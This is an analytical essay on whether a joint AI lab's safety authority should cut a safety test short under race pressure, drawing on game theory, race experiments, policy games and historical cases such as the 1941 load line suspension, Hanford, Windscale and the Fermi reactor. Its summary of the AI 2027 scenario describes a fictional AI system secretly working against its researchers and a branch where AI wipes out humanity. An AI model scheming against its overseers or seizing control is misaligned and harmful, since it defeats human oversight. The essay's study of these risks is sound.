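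Katzke and Futerman think this reasoning leaves out most of the dangers of racing. States have reason to race only if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. But if it does, a rival about to lose has a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the work is finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat the great powers' armies would also be catastrophic, and the sudden jump in ability that such an advantage requires would leave very little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system could give a few people enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

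Adding one of these harms to the first calculation changes the result considerably. Suppose that shortening the test speeds up the lab and so adds a 4 per cent chance of a war as bad as an accident. The short test then has an expected loss of 12 + 0.2L, and the full test is the better choice whenever L is below 78, compared with 38 before. The 4 per cent is invented, but members who assume zero are also guessing.

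Many advocates of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman see it as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman recommend a verified agreement because each state needs to check that the other is holding back.

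They make a strong case against starting a race. The case is weaker once the rival has announced that its newest system does most of its research, because the rival is plainly not holding back, and in a trust dilemma the best reply to a racer is to race. Nor could anyone negotiate and verify an agreement within ten days. But the dangers of war and of losing control would remain, so the members would still have to show that moving a few months faster was worth those risks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the letter with ten signatures could help create the emergency it describes, especially if it leaked.

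### People playing the race

The models assume that players calculate well, which people under pressure may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people in an online race, with each person playing a company. In every round, a player chose Safe development and moved one step, or Unsafe development and moved one and a half steps for higher immediate pay. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. This risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

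At the 60 per cent maximum, the payoffs resemble a trust dilemma for players who never change their choice. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player can expect about 59 units from always playing Safe and 49 from always playing Unsafe. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, a player can expect about 5 units from always playing Safe and 27 from always playing Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. In an analysis they had not planned, the strongest predictor was the opponent's last move. When the race was level and a player had just played Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were roughly 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

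The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often when both players had just chosen Safe, but that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the pattern seems to have reversed. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it could not measure how much competition changed people's behaviour. The danger fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an accident at a frontier lab could hurt everyone.

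Still, a rival's recent recklessness affected these players more than the difference between a 60 and a 90 per cent risk of losing everything. If governments behave at all similarly, what the members request will depend more on the rival's latest announcement than on the authority's estimate of the danger. Researchers should be wary of using AI players in place of people here, because *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models playing the same game adopted more extreme strategies than humans did.

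### Crisis games

Policy games add the bargaining and confusion that such experiments leave out. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Alphabet and Baidu, while facilitators decide how the world reacts. The facilitators had run 43 games by 2024 and noticed that players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them. Katzke and Futerman, who cite their findings, note that runners-up in the race regularly turned to military conflict.

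TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris where 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played the game. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator warned that this made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the people behind the game, told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) that the race depends heavily on who holds power in the United States. Axios reported that players can still prioritise safety if they treat it as part of national security. That would help a joint lab's safety authority, because defence ministries would have their own reason to want the test. But the facilitators set the odds of each disaster, so the games are better evidence of how players argue than of how dangerous a real race would be.

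The closest exercise to the members' situation comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game in which participants advised the US President. They first heard that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government help. Participants had to judge both claims without being able to verify either.

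Participants who worried most about falling behind China recommended accelerating American work or slowing China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Those who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. A safety authority's six-month test is a procedure of this kind.

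The disagreement is mildly encouraging for the authority, because it suggests that news of a rival's advance does not automatically unite everyone who hears it. But Predd and colleagues do not report how many participants took each side, and people recommending a course of action in a two-turn game don't face voters or a real adversary. No one played a regulator with the power to refuse, though RAND has the means to add that role. Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions of the institute's AGI games across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session.

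Games with several governments would be even more useful. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet ministers, but each country played separately, and the crisis involved criminals misusing a government-backed model, with no race against another country. A version with all three cabinets, one shared lab and a safety authority could test whether the governments would sign the same letter.

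### The committee vote in AI 2027

The choice between testing and speed also appears in fiction. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose newest system does much of the company's AI research. Its researchers find evidence, but not proof, that the system is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system while a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind.

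The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes narrowly to carry on with quick fixes, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it votes narrowly to slow down, and researchers replace the system with one they can monitor. Both endings are invented, so neither is evidence about the real danger. The same facts support either vote, and the result depends on how committee members weigh an uncertain fault against a rival they cannot see clearly. Unlike the joint lab's members, the committee is divided, so some people on it argue for caution.

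In the slower ending, the American government protects OpenBrain's lead by giving it computing power from other companies. The joint lab's members could likewise answer the rival's announcement by adding computers and staff instead of shortening the test. If that kept the lab's chance of winning at 78 per cent instead of 70, the full test would be the better choice even if the members thought a rival's win was as bad as an accident.

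## The 1941 suspension of the load line treaty

Governments have set aside a shared safety rule for speed before. On 9 August 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt suspended US obligations under a treaty that limited how deeply merchant ships could be loaded. The United States was still neutral in the Second World War, but it was helping to supply Britain, and ships were scarce. A closer legal precedent for a joint lab's problem is hard to find. Many states had agreed to protect lives by limiting how much ships carried, and some of them then decided, under an outside threat, that the limit was more dangerous than heavier loading.

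### Marks on a ship's side

A load line is a mark on the hull that the water may not cover. A ship sits lower as it takes on cargo, and the height of hull above the water, called the freeboard, keeps waves off the deck and leaves spare buoyancy if the ship starts to flood. Owners earn more from each extra ton, but the crew bears most of the added risk. The British call the mark the Plimsoll line, after Samuel Plimsoll, a Victorian politician who campaigned against overloading.

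Marine Review (1931), an American trade journal, called the 1930 treaty the first attempt to regulate ship loading internationally. Experts did much of the work beforehand, in peacetime. In December 1929 the British ambassador in Washington, Esme Howard, sent the American government a committee's report on load lines and asked whether it could be a basis for talks. An American committee spent two years on the same subject. Delegates signed the treaty in London on 5 July 1930, and it came into force on 1 January 1933.

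The *International Convention Respecting Load Lines, 1930* covered merchant ships of 150 tons or more on international voyages. How deeply a ship could be loaded depended on its type, the part of the ocean and the season. No new ship could go to sea until surveyors had inspected and marked it. The ship's own government appointed the surveyors and took full responsibility for the certificate, which lasted up to five years. Officials at foreign ports could check that a ship had a valid certificate, that its mark was in the right place and that it wasn't overloaded.

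Under Article 20, any government could propose a change to the treaty through the British government, but the change took effect only if every party accepted it. Under Article 25, a government that had been bound by the treaty for five years could leave by giving twelve months' notice. The United States could therefore have given notice in the summer of 1941, but it would have had to obey the load lines until the summer of 1942. The treaty had no clause for suspending it in wartime.

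A protocol had once given the Americans a quicker way to change the rules for tankers. During the treaty's first five years, the United States could ask Britain to call a conference on tanker freeboard, and the other governments promised to accept the conference's conclusions unless one of them objected within six months. The five years ended at the start of 1938, three and a half years before the United States decided it wanted its tankers to carry more.

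### From a conversation to a proclamation

The U.S. State Department's *Suspension of the Load Line Convention for the duration of the emergency* begins with a conversation that the Acting Secretary of State recorded on 26 June 1941. Between 10 and 26 July, the department exchanged four telegrams with John Winant, the American ambassador in London. London was the obvious place to start because any formal proposal to change the treaty had to go through the British government.

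Harold Ickes, the official in charge of petroleum supplies, made a request about load lines on 17 July, according to Briggs's editorial comment *The Attorney General Invokes Rebus Sic Stantibus* (American Journal of International Law, 1942). A few days later, New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle reported in *100 American Tankers for Britain* (1941) that Washington had asked American tanker owners to transfer another 100 ships to the British war effort. Each transfer left one fewer tanker for American customers, and loading the remaining tankers deeper would make up part of the loss.

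On 28 July the Acting Attorney General, Francis Biddle, advised Roosevelt in a written opinion that the United States could suspend the treaty by itself. The State Department telegraphed its ambassador in Cuba on 1 August, and London again on the 7th and the 9th, the day of the proclamation. The department announced that it had conferred with the eight American republics that were parties to the treaty (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay) and that all had agreed. Winant's next telegram arrived on 15 August, six days after the suspension.

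In his proclamation, Roosevelt declared that "changed conditions" had given the United States "an unquestioned right and privilege" to treat the convention as inoperative. He also complained of "the partial and imperfect enforcement of the Convention", meaning that other countries were no longer keeping to the rule. The suspension was to last as long as the emergency, with no date for a review. It covered American ports and waters as well as the country's own obligations, so it removed both the treaty's limits on American ships and its check on foreign ships in American harbours.

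The United States suspended the treaty in 44 days with the support of Biddle's legal opinion, which came only eleven days after Ickes's request. Many governments needed to give a year's notice to leave the treaty lawfully.

### "Things standing thus"

Biddle relied on the doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for "things standing thus". It holds that a treaty stops binding the parties when the basic conditions on which they made it have essentially changed. If two countries agree to share a river and the river dries up, neither can sensibly demand its share of the water. It is hard to settle which changes count and who should decide, because a government that wants to escape a treaty can nearly always find something that has changed.

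Biddle argued that the load line convention assumed peacetime conditions, which were now "in almost complete abeyance". His argument had some merit, because the rule stopped shipowners from competing by overloading, and by 1941 governments were directing much of the world's shipping for war. If some countries had also stopped enforcing the limits, those that still obeyed were giving up cargo space for a standard that was no longer fully shared.

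Briggs attacked nearly every step of the opinion. A 1934 study by Chesney Hill had found that the doctrine served to carry out what the parties intended when they made a treaty, and Briggs listed governments and courts, from Switzerland to Persia, that had used it this way. On this account, Biddle had to show that the parties meant the load lines to apply only in peacetime, and a great war could not prove that by itself. Biddle also used the doctrine to suspend a treaty, although Hill had observed that lawyers usually treated it as a reason for ending one.

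Biddle's opinion quoted the British lawyer John Fischer Williams but left out his conclusion that no state could use the doctrine on its own declaration. Either all the interested parties had to agree that the essential conditions had changed, or a tribunal had to decide it. Biddle also cited the sixth edition of a standard textbook, Oppenheim's *International Law*, which had not yet come out. Briggs wrote that the citations "will trap only those who fail to check them". He looked up the same section in the fifth edition, and the pages Biddle cited from another leading work, and found that neither supported the claim.

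The agreement of the eight republics did not satisfy Article 20 either, because that article required every party to accept a change. Briggs pointed out that neither Biddle nor Roosevelt had claimed to be following it. Washington looked for another route because nobody could realistically have collected all the signatures while much of maritime Europe was at war or under occupation, but that did not make the route lawful. Briggs seems clearly right on the law. Wehberg (1959) made much the same argument 17 years later in *Pacta Sunt Servanda*, that changed circumstances give no state a right to end or alter a treaty alone.

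The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties later kept the doctrine but made it much harder to use. Under Article 62, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. The state must notify the other parties and give them three months to object, though it can act sooner in cases of special urgency.

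Biddle's argument would probably fail the last of those conditions. The obligation to keep a ship's mark above the water was the same in 1941 as in 1930, and the war had only made it more burdensome. A single member of a joint lab would have even less chance of escaping a six-month test this way, since states that set up a lab partly because they fear outside programmes could hardly claim that they did not foresee a rival's advance. Members acting together would not need Article 62, because they could change the rule by consent.

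No court reviewed the suspension beforehand, and the objections appeared in print only in 1942, after the United States had entered the war. Yoo and Delahunty (2001), in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty*, used the 1941 opinion as a precedent when the White House asked whether the president could suspend parts of a treaty with Russia that prevented tests of missile defences. They concluded that the president could, and that this power under the American constitution did not depend on whether the suspension broke international law. Other countries might impose sanctions, but in their view it was up to the president to weigh that risk.

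Yoo and Delahunty were government lawyers arguing for the powers of the president they served, and they acknowledge that James Madison took the opposite view in 1793. But their memorandum shows how a later government can cite a doubtful exception as precedent when it wants one of its own. A joint lab's statute would face the same problem, because each member's lawyers would advise on whether that member had to obey the statute.

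### How badly did anyone need the space?

Briggs also doubted that deeper loading would achieve much, but this objection is only partly right. Under the aid programme, American tankers carried oil from Caribbean and Gulf ports to places north of Cape Hatteras, in North Carolina, and British or other foreign ships took it across the Atlantic. The treaty limited loads only on international voyages, so it did not apply to a trip from Texas to New York, and the United States had already relaxed its own rules for coastal shipping before Ickes made the request. The treaty did restrict loads on trips to New York from foreign ports in the Caribbean.

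A rough calculation with invented figures suggests what was at stake. Suppose a tanker is 150 metres long and 20 metres wide, fills 80 per cent of that rectangle at the waterline and normally carries 13,000 tonnes of oil. Loading it 30 centimetres deeper displaces another 720 cubic metres of sea water, enough to support about 740 tonnes of extra cargo. The gain is under 6 per cent per ship, but eighteen such tankers would together carry one additional shipload on every voyage, without anyone building another ship. The real gain depended on how much deeper each ship could go.

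In October 1941, about two months after the proclamation, Ickes's office announced that the British were returning forty tankers to normal American service. *Outline of Shipping*, a chapter of a British official history in the online library ibiblio, also describes a much more hopeful outlook by that autumn. Ships were spending less time in port, and in August and again from October to December Britain gained more dry cargo shipping than it lost. According to an earlier chapter, delays at sea, in port and under repair had seriously reduced what the existing fleet could carry after the fall of France in 1940. Clearing those delays added capacity without reducing freeboard.

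The shortage was real, however. Losses at sea were heavy again in early 1942, and the extra space may have been more valuable than when Roosevelt asked for it. A reviewer could fairly have argued for restoring the limits in October and for suspending them again in March, but the proclamation had no end date, so nobody had to argue for either.

### Deeper loading in Britain

The British government took a different approach, at least at first. According to Hansard (1941), the official record of Parliament's debates, a member asked in March whether the Plimsoll line was still operating, and the minister replied, "Most certainly." By April the government was closing up the shelter decks of some ships and giving those ships new load lines.

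This worked because the convention measured freeboard from the highest complete deck whose openings the crew could permanently close. If a ship's shelter deck was open, surveyors had to measure from the deck below. Once the owner closed the openings, they could measure from the shelter deck, and the ship could lawfully load deeper. Ministers had used the same method in the First World War. Hansard (1917) records that in February 1917 the government denied it was abolishing the load line and said it had been advised that closing the openings did not increase the danger.

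In the April 1941 exchange in Hansard, R. J. Taylor, a member of Parliament, warned that the added weight would strain the ships' structure, that bad weather would do more damage on deck and that deeper ships would be slower. The government answered that it would give a ship a new load line only if its structure justified one. In August, according to Hansard, another member reported anxiety over "the raising of the Plimsoll line", and the minister promised that any deeper loading would come with "a very full regard to the safety of the ships" and their crews. The minister gave no figures for the extra cargo or the extra risk.

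Even a complete list of lost ships would not show how dangerous the deeper loading was. A freighter that sank in an Atlantic storm might have survived with another foot of freeboard, but torpedo damage or a rushed repair could just as easily have sunk it. The British method still looks better than the American one because it kept the principle that a ship's load should match its hull, and it let a surveyor refuse a weak ship. The American suspension lifted the treaty's limit regardless of the ship's condition. A joint lab would follow the British method if it shortened a test only after adding a safeguard that partly made up for the lost weeks of testing.

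### Restoring the rule and planning for the next war

Roosevelt's successor, Truman (1945), restored the limits by revoking the suspension on 21 December 1945, with effect from 1 January 1946, because it was "no longer necessary or desirable". The suspension had lasted nearly four years and five months and ended four months after the war. The Philippines joined the convention in 1949 (Supreme Court of the Philippines, *International Load Line Convention*), so the treaty had survived as a working rule.

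This turned out better than the example of the three-member lab, where one state could block a return to the six-month test after the members had amended the statute. Roosevelt had not changed the text of the convention, so one president could restore the old limits without anyone else's consent. It also helped that the war had a clear end. A race between AI programmes might not have one, so a suspension "for the duration of the emergency" could become permanent.

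Some treaties already allowed parties to suspend them. In 1939 Roosevelt had suspended the London Naval Treaty of 1936, which limited warships, by giving notice under its own provisions. Several other parties had suspended it first, since they could not limit their navies during a war. After 1945 governments put similar provisions into maritime safety treaties.

The 1948 Safety of Life at Sea Convention, reproduced in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, lets a government suspend all or some of the detailed safety regulations if it considers itself affected by a war, even if it is neutral, as the United States was in 1941. The government must immediately notify the international organisation that administers the treaty, which informs the other governments, and must do the same when the suspension ends. Other countries keep all their rights to inspect its ships in their ports.

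Article 31 of a later load line treaty, the United Nations Treaty Series' *International Convention on Load Lines, 1966*, has the same arrangement, with the same duty of notice and the same protection for port inspections. It also lets a government suspend the treaty in extraordinary circumstances other than war that affect its vital interests. Outsiders can recognise a war fairly easily, but almost any government could describe a rival's sudden advance in AI as an extraordinary circumstance, and the clause leaves that judgement to the government that wants to suspend.

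These clauses would have made Roosevelt's decision lawful without making it much harder. They do not require anyone's permission or set a time limit. They do add a public record and leave foreign officials free to stop an overloaded ship, so an owner who loaded deeper under a suspension would at least have to consider which ports the ship would visit.

### No authority to persuade

Nobody in 1941 had the role that a joint lab's safety authority would have. Each government certified its own ships, and no international body had to approve a deeper load, so the episode cannot show how independent experts behave when every government wants the same answer from them. Biddle came closest, but he worked for the president who had to sign the proclamation. The objectors were a law professor and a few members of the British Parliament, none of whom could block the suspension.

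An overloaded ship mainly threatened its own crew, and each loss was limited to one ship and its cargo. Surveyors also had long experience of what happened to ships with too little freeboard. The damage from a joint lab would not be limited in this way, and the lab would have no comparable experience to draw on.

Port inspection, the strongest protection in the postwar clauses, depends on ships having to travel. A harbour official in another country can see how low a tanker is sitting in the water before it leaves. A model that researchers use inside the joint lab stays there, so an outside government could examine it only if the statute had already placed that government's inspectors in the building.

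## Nuclear safety decisions made under wartime and Cold War urgency

Early nuclear programmes resemble a joint AI lab more closely than merchant shipping does. An accident could harm people many miles away, experts had few past accidents to learn from, and governments often hurried because of what another country might be doing. Official histories and inquiries describe safety decisions made under these conditions at a plutonium factory in Washington State, a military reactor in north-west England and a commercial reactor near Detroit. The Detroit case is the most useful for judging how a safety authority might fare, because a committee of experts put its doubts in writing before the government decided.

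### Cooling times at Hanford

The United States built the world's first plutonium factory at Hanford, in Washington State, for its wartime atomic bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. Reactors turned some of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium. Workers dissolved the fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which released radioactive gases through a tall chimney. The most dangerous was iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland.

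Waiting is a very effective protection against iodine-131, because half of it decays every eight days.

| Cooling time before workers dissolve the fuel | Iodine-131 left |
|---|---|
| 4 days | 71% |
| 16 days | 25% |
| 96 days | 0.02% |

During the war the army wanted plutonium as soon as possible. According to the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, Hanford at first processed fuel after only a few days of cooling, which is the main reason why most of its iodine escaped between 1944 and 1947. The total for those years was about 685,000 curies. (One curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium.)

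The hurry probably saved weeks. Another month of cooling would have cut the iodine in each batch by more than 90 per cent. It would also have delayed the first delivery of plutonium by a month, but later deliveries could have followed at the same rate, because fuel would have left storage as fast as it went in. The bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945 contained Hanford plutonium, so another month of cooling might have delayed its use until September.

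Hardly anyone outside the project was in a position to object. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in 1994, describes how the contractor, Du Pont, proposed a practice evacuation. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, refused because it would ruin the project's secrecy. In 1946 two security agents took a Hanford biologist round nearby farms, where he used a false name and posed as an agriculture official so that he could measure iodine in the animals' thyroids without the farmers finding out.

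The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over in 1947. Its advisers told it that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". By 1949 cooling times of 90 to 100 days were common, and Hanford had fitted scrubbers that removed an estimated 90 per cent of the iodine from the gas. Daily emissions fell to about a thousandth of their wartime peak. The commission had changed its practice, but no law prevented it from changing back.

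### The Green Run

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The US Air Force hoped that detecting gases from Soviet plutonium plants would show how many more bombs the Soviets could build. In trial flights, its instruments had lost track of Hanford's gases within two miles, because Hanford now released so little. On 25 October the Air Force, the commission and General Electric, which by then ran the site, agreed to release much more on purpose.

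Early on 3 December, workers dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, with the scrubbers turned off. The fuel held about a thousand times as much iodine-131 as it would have after 96 days, and without scrubbers roughly ten times as much of that iodine could escape. About 8,000 curies went up the chimney, about 1 per cent of what Hanford had released in its worst years, but ACHRE thinks it was almost certainly the site's largest single-day release.

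The weather was unsuitable. The historian Michele Gerber, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies*, explains that the area is always foggy in late autumn, and the planners weren't ready until November. The gases hung over the area for several days. On some plants, scientists measured up to 400 times the level Hanford considered safe for livestock over the long term. According to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*, iodine reached vegetation as far as Klamath Falls in southern Oregon.

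Accounts of the decision conflict. Jack Healy, the Hanford scientist who gave the go-ahead that evening, later remembered no pressure from the Air Force. A colleague, Carl Gamertsfelder, told a newspaper that "we didn't want the release to be done then", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret 1949 Radiation Experiment*. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, wrote that month that the risk had been "negligible", but that his health staff would resist a repeat. Nobody yet knew that people, especially children, take in most of their iodine-131 by drinking milk from cows that graze on contaminated grass. Healy later thought Parker would have objected strongly if he had known this.

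The Green Run was meant to gather information about a rival, not to speed up plutonium production, and ACHRE found little sign that anyone used the results. Aircraft did detect the gases more than 100 miles away. But the Air Force's classified histories do not mention the test, and a 1952 report on how to find plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine surveys. The government seems to have exceeded its own limits to get information it could largely have obtained without doing so.

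GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety*, a report by Congress's auditors, judged that the Green Run test was not unsafe by the standards of 1949, although the release exceeded local internal limits. In the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*, the advisory committee concluded that no published body of law then restricted such releases. The test stayed secret until 1986, so it prompted no new law. The United States has since passed many environmental laws, but the committee was not sure they would prevent another Green Run, because secrecy can undermine the reviews they require.

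This case comes closest to unanimous pressure among the nuclear cases. The military, the commission and the contractor all agreed to the test, and the people living downwind could not object because they did not know about it.

### Windscale and the hydrogen bomb

Britain made plutonium for its first atomic bombs in two reactors, called piles, at Windscale on the Cumbrian coast. Fans cooled each pile by blowing air through a graphite block filled with cartridges, which were uranium rods in aluminium cans with fins to carry off heat.

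The staff at Windscale were in a hurry from the start. In 1950, while they were preparing the first pile, managers decided that it would react better with less metal in the core and that the easiest solution was to trim the fuel cartridges' fins. Lowry (2017) writes that there was no time to ship the cartridges back to the factory, so staff trimmed them on site.

The demand for tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, put much more strain on the piles, whose designers had planned only for plutonium. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb far more powerful than any British weapon. Sun describes how the pressure to catch up then fell on Windscale and on William Penney's weapons scientists, who wanted tritium. Windscale made it from cartridges of lithium and magnesium, an alloy that burns easily, and later versions packed more of the alloy into less casing. Lithium also absorbs neutrons,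 so the staff used slightly enriched uranium to keep the reaction going.

The British government was rushing partly out of fear of the Soviet Union. It also expected an international ban on nuclear tests and wanted to finish its own first, and it hoped that a working hydrogen bomb would persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again. American progress and the expected test ban therefore put as much pressure on Windscale as the Soviet Union did.

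John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research, had raised the most important objection years earlier, when he insisted on filters at the top of the piles' chimneys. According to Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl*, people mocked the filters as an expensive delay and called them "Cockcroft's Follies".

Neutrons gradually store energy in graphite, and operators had to release it periodically by carefully heating the core. During one such release in October 1957, part of the first pile at Windscale overheated. By 10 October the fuel was on fire, and the next day the staff put it out with water. The filters caught roughly 90 per cent of the escaping radioactive material. No one ordered an evacuation, but according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*, the authorities poured away milk from 200 square miles of countryside.

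The hurry may have caused the fire, but nobody can prove it. Lorna Arnold, the British atomic programme's official historian, studied the government's papers after their release but could not establish whether the fire began in a uranium cartridge or a tritium one, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The tritium cartridges were in the pile only because of the hydrogen bomb. If the fire began in a uranium cartridge, it might have happened even without them.

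Penney led the official inquiry, although the tritium was for his own laboratory. He was well qualified, but he could hardly judge neutrally whether the demand for it had been reasonable. The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, published a summary and kept Penney's full report secret for decades, largely because he feared it would damage his talks with the Americans.

Parliament responded with the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act of 1959, which set up a system of inspection and required anyone who wanted to run a nuclear reactor to get a government licence. It exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale at the time of the fire. The authority strengthened its own safety branch, but Windscale came under the licensing system only after a new state company took it over in 1971, and the authority's remaining sites followed in 1990.

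The Windscale piles never ran again. Britain tested its first true hydrogen bomb on 8 November 1957, four weeks after the fire, and the United States resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958, so the government got most of what it had wanted by hurrying. It is much less clear how many months the Windscale tritium saved, or whether the Americans would have resumed cooperation anyway.

### A warning about a reactor near Detroit

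The American commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power, two jobs that were difficult to combine. It relied on a committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, for safety advice. Mazuzan and Walker's *Insuring Against Catastrophe* and the later chapters of their official history, *Controlling the Atom* (1984), describe how the commission and the committee clashed over a reactor named after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

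In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes at least as much new fuel as it uses, at Lagoona Beach, 29 miles from Detroit and about as far from Toledo. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water, would cool the core. The reactor was designed to produce 100 megawatts of electricity, compared with 1.7 from the only comparable American reactor, an experimental one in Idaho.

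The Idaho reactor had also shown a worrying fault. In a stable reactor, the chain reaction slows as the core gets hotter, but in this one it sped up under some conditions. In November 1955, scientists deliberately took the reactor close to the danger point, ready to shut it down fast. The operator misunderstood the shutdown order and used the slower of two methods, and part of the core melted during the two-second incident.

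The safety committee met the Detroit company's experts on 3 June 1956 and sent its findings three days later. It unanimously found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the company could run the reactor there without danger to the public, though it knew of no facts showing that the reactor would be unsafe. It wanted more experiments but doubted that they would be finished by the company's planned start date. It also wanted the commission to press on with a second, larger Idaho reactor, the closest thing to a prototype of the Detroit one.

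Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the committee, said he was about 95 per cent sure that the experiments would give the necessary assurance, while some of his colleagues were only 50 per cent sure. Brooks worried less about the problems already on the list than about "serious surprises which were not anticipated by the designers", possibly in some trivial detail. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the danger and let the commission decide how much risk the programme was worth.

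The commission's staff accepted most of the committee's list but thought the company could solve the problems while it built the reactor. Under their plan, the company could start building immediately, but the commission would refuse an operating licence until it was satisfied about safety. Harold Vance, one of the commissioners, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit on so little evidence, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". On 1 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one.

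The staff's argument was reasonable, because an unfinished reactor cannot melt down. A joint lab could likewise argue for training a model now and deciding later whether anyone may use it. But the pressure to approve use grows as more money is spent on building. In June, before the commission had decided whether to allow construction, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August.

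### The people who feared the rivals opposed the permit

In 1956, many members of Congress thought that the United States was losing the race for nuclear power to Britain and the Soviet Union. Senator Albert Gore called it "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat". Clarence Cannon, who chaired the House committee that controlled spending, complained that the commission had no plan to keep any lead the country had.

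Yet some of the people who worried most about the race were also the permit's fiercest critics. Gore and Representative Chet Holifield wanted the government itself to build several experimental reactors, and Holifield wanted reactors on isolated sites. The House rejected their bill by 203 to 191 in late July, mainly because Republicans preferred private industry. Holifield then attacked the Detroit permit as reckless. He could push for speed and still oppose the permit because he had a faster plan that did not put an untried reactor near a big city.

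The warning became public through another disagreement. Thomas Murray, the commissioner who later voted against the permit, read the committee's conclusions to Cannon's subcommittee because he wanted more money for safety research. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy and had long feuded with Strauss. When Anderson asked for the full letter, the commission sent it on the condition that he keep it confidential, and he returned it. It later turned out that Harold Price, the official in charge of licensing, had already given the company a copy. The commission released the letter in October and admitted that asking for secrecy had been a mistake.

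On 31 August three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the commission to suspend the permit and hold a public hearing. The commission granted only the hearing, which ran on and off from January to August 1957 and filled 3,919 pages of transcript. Price warned the commission's consultants that testifying for the other side might be a crime, and no nuclear expert volunteered to speak for the unions. But the unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, could question members of the safety committee, who still stood by their 1956 letter.

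While the hearing was under way, the commission signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in aid. Sigal called the commission's double role "an invitation to schizophrenia". Congress's atomic energy committee refused to authorise the money and instead put $1.5 million into general research on fast breeders, which was close to what the safety experts had asked for.

The pressure was therefore far from unanimous. The safety committee had allies among the commissioners, in Congress and in the unions. Michigan's politicians were divided. Beyond Nuclear (2016), a campaign group, quotes a speech from that summer in which Senator Pat McNamara accused the commission of giving the company "aid and comfort". The governor was angry at first but later accepted the permit's conditions as adequate.

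The safety committee's allies had mixed motives. It was an election year, and Democrats and unions had wanted more public power stations long before the dispute over the sodium-cooled reactor. Anderson and Holifield helped the unions plan their challenge partly because it would embarrass the Republicans. The committee therefore benefited from quarrels that had very little to do with safety. A joint lab's safety authority might benefit in the same way, as long as the lab's members still disagreed about something.

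### A safety rule inside a law to speed up the industry

Anderson got his reforms because the commission and the industry needed Congress to pass a bill covering reactor accidents. Insurers would cover an accident for no more than $60 million, and General Electric said it would stop work on a power station near Chicago unless the government covered more. Anderson attached his changes to the bill. The commission disliked them but didn't fight them because it wanted the rest of the bill so much.

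U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957) promised up to $500 million per accident; its stated aims were to protect the public and encourage the industry. It made the safety committee a permanent statutory body and required it to review every application for a power reactor. The commission had to publish the committee's reports, except for classified material, and hold a public hearing on every reactor. The duty to publish remains, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* it also covers licence renewals.

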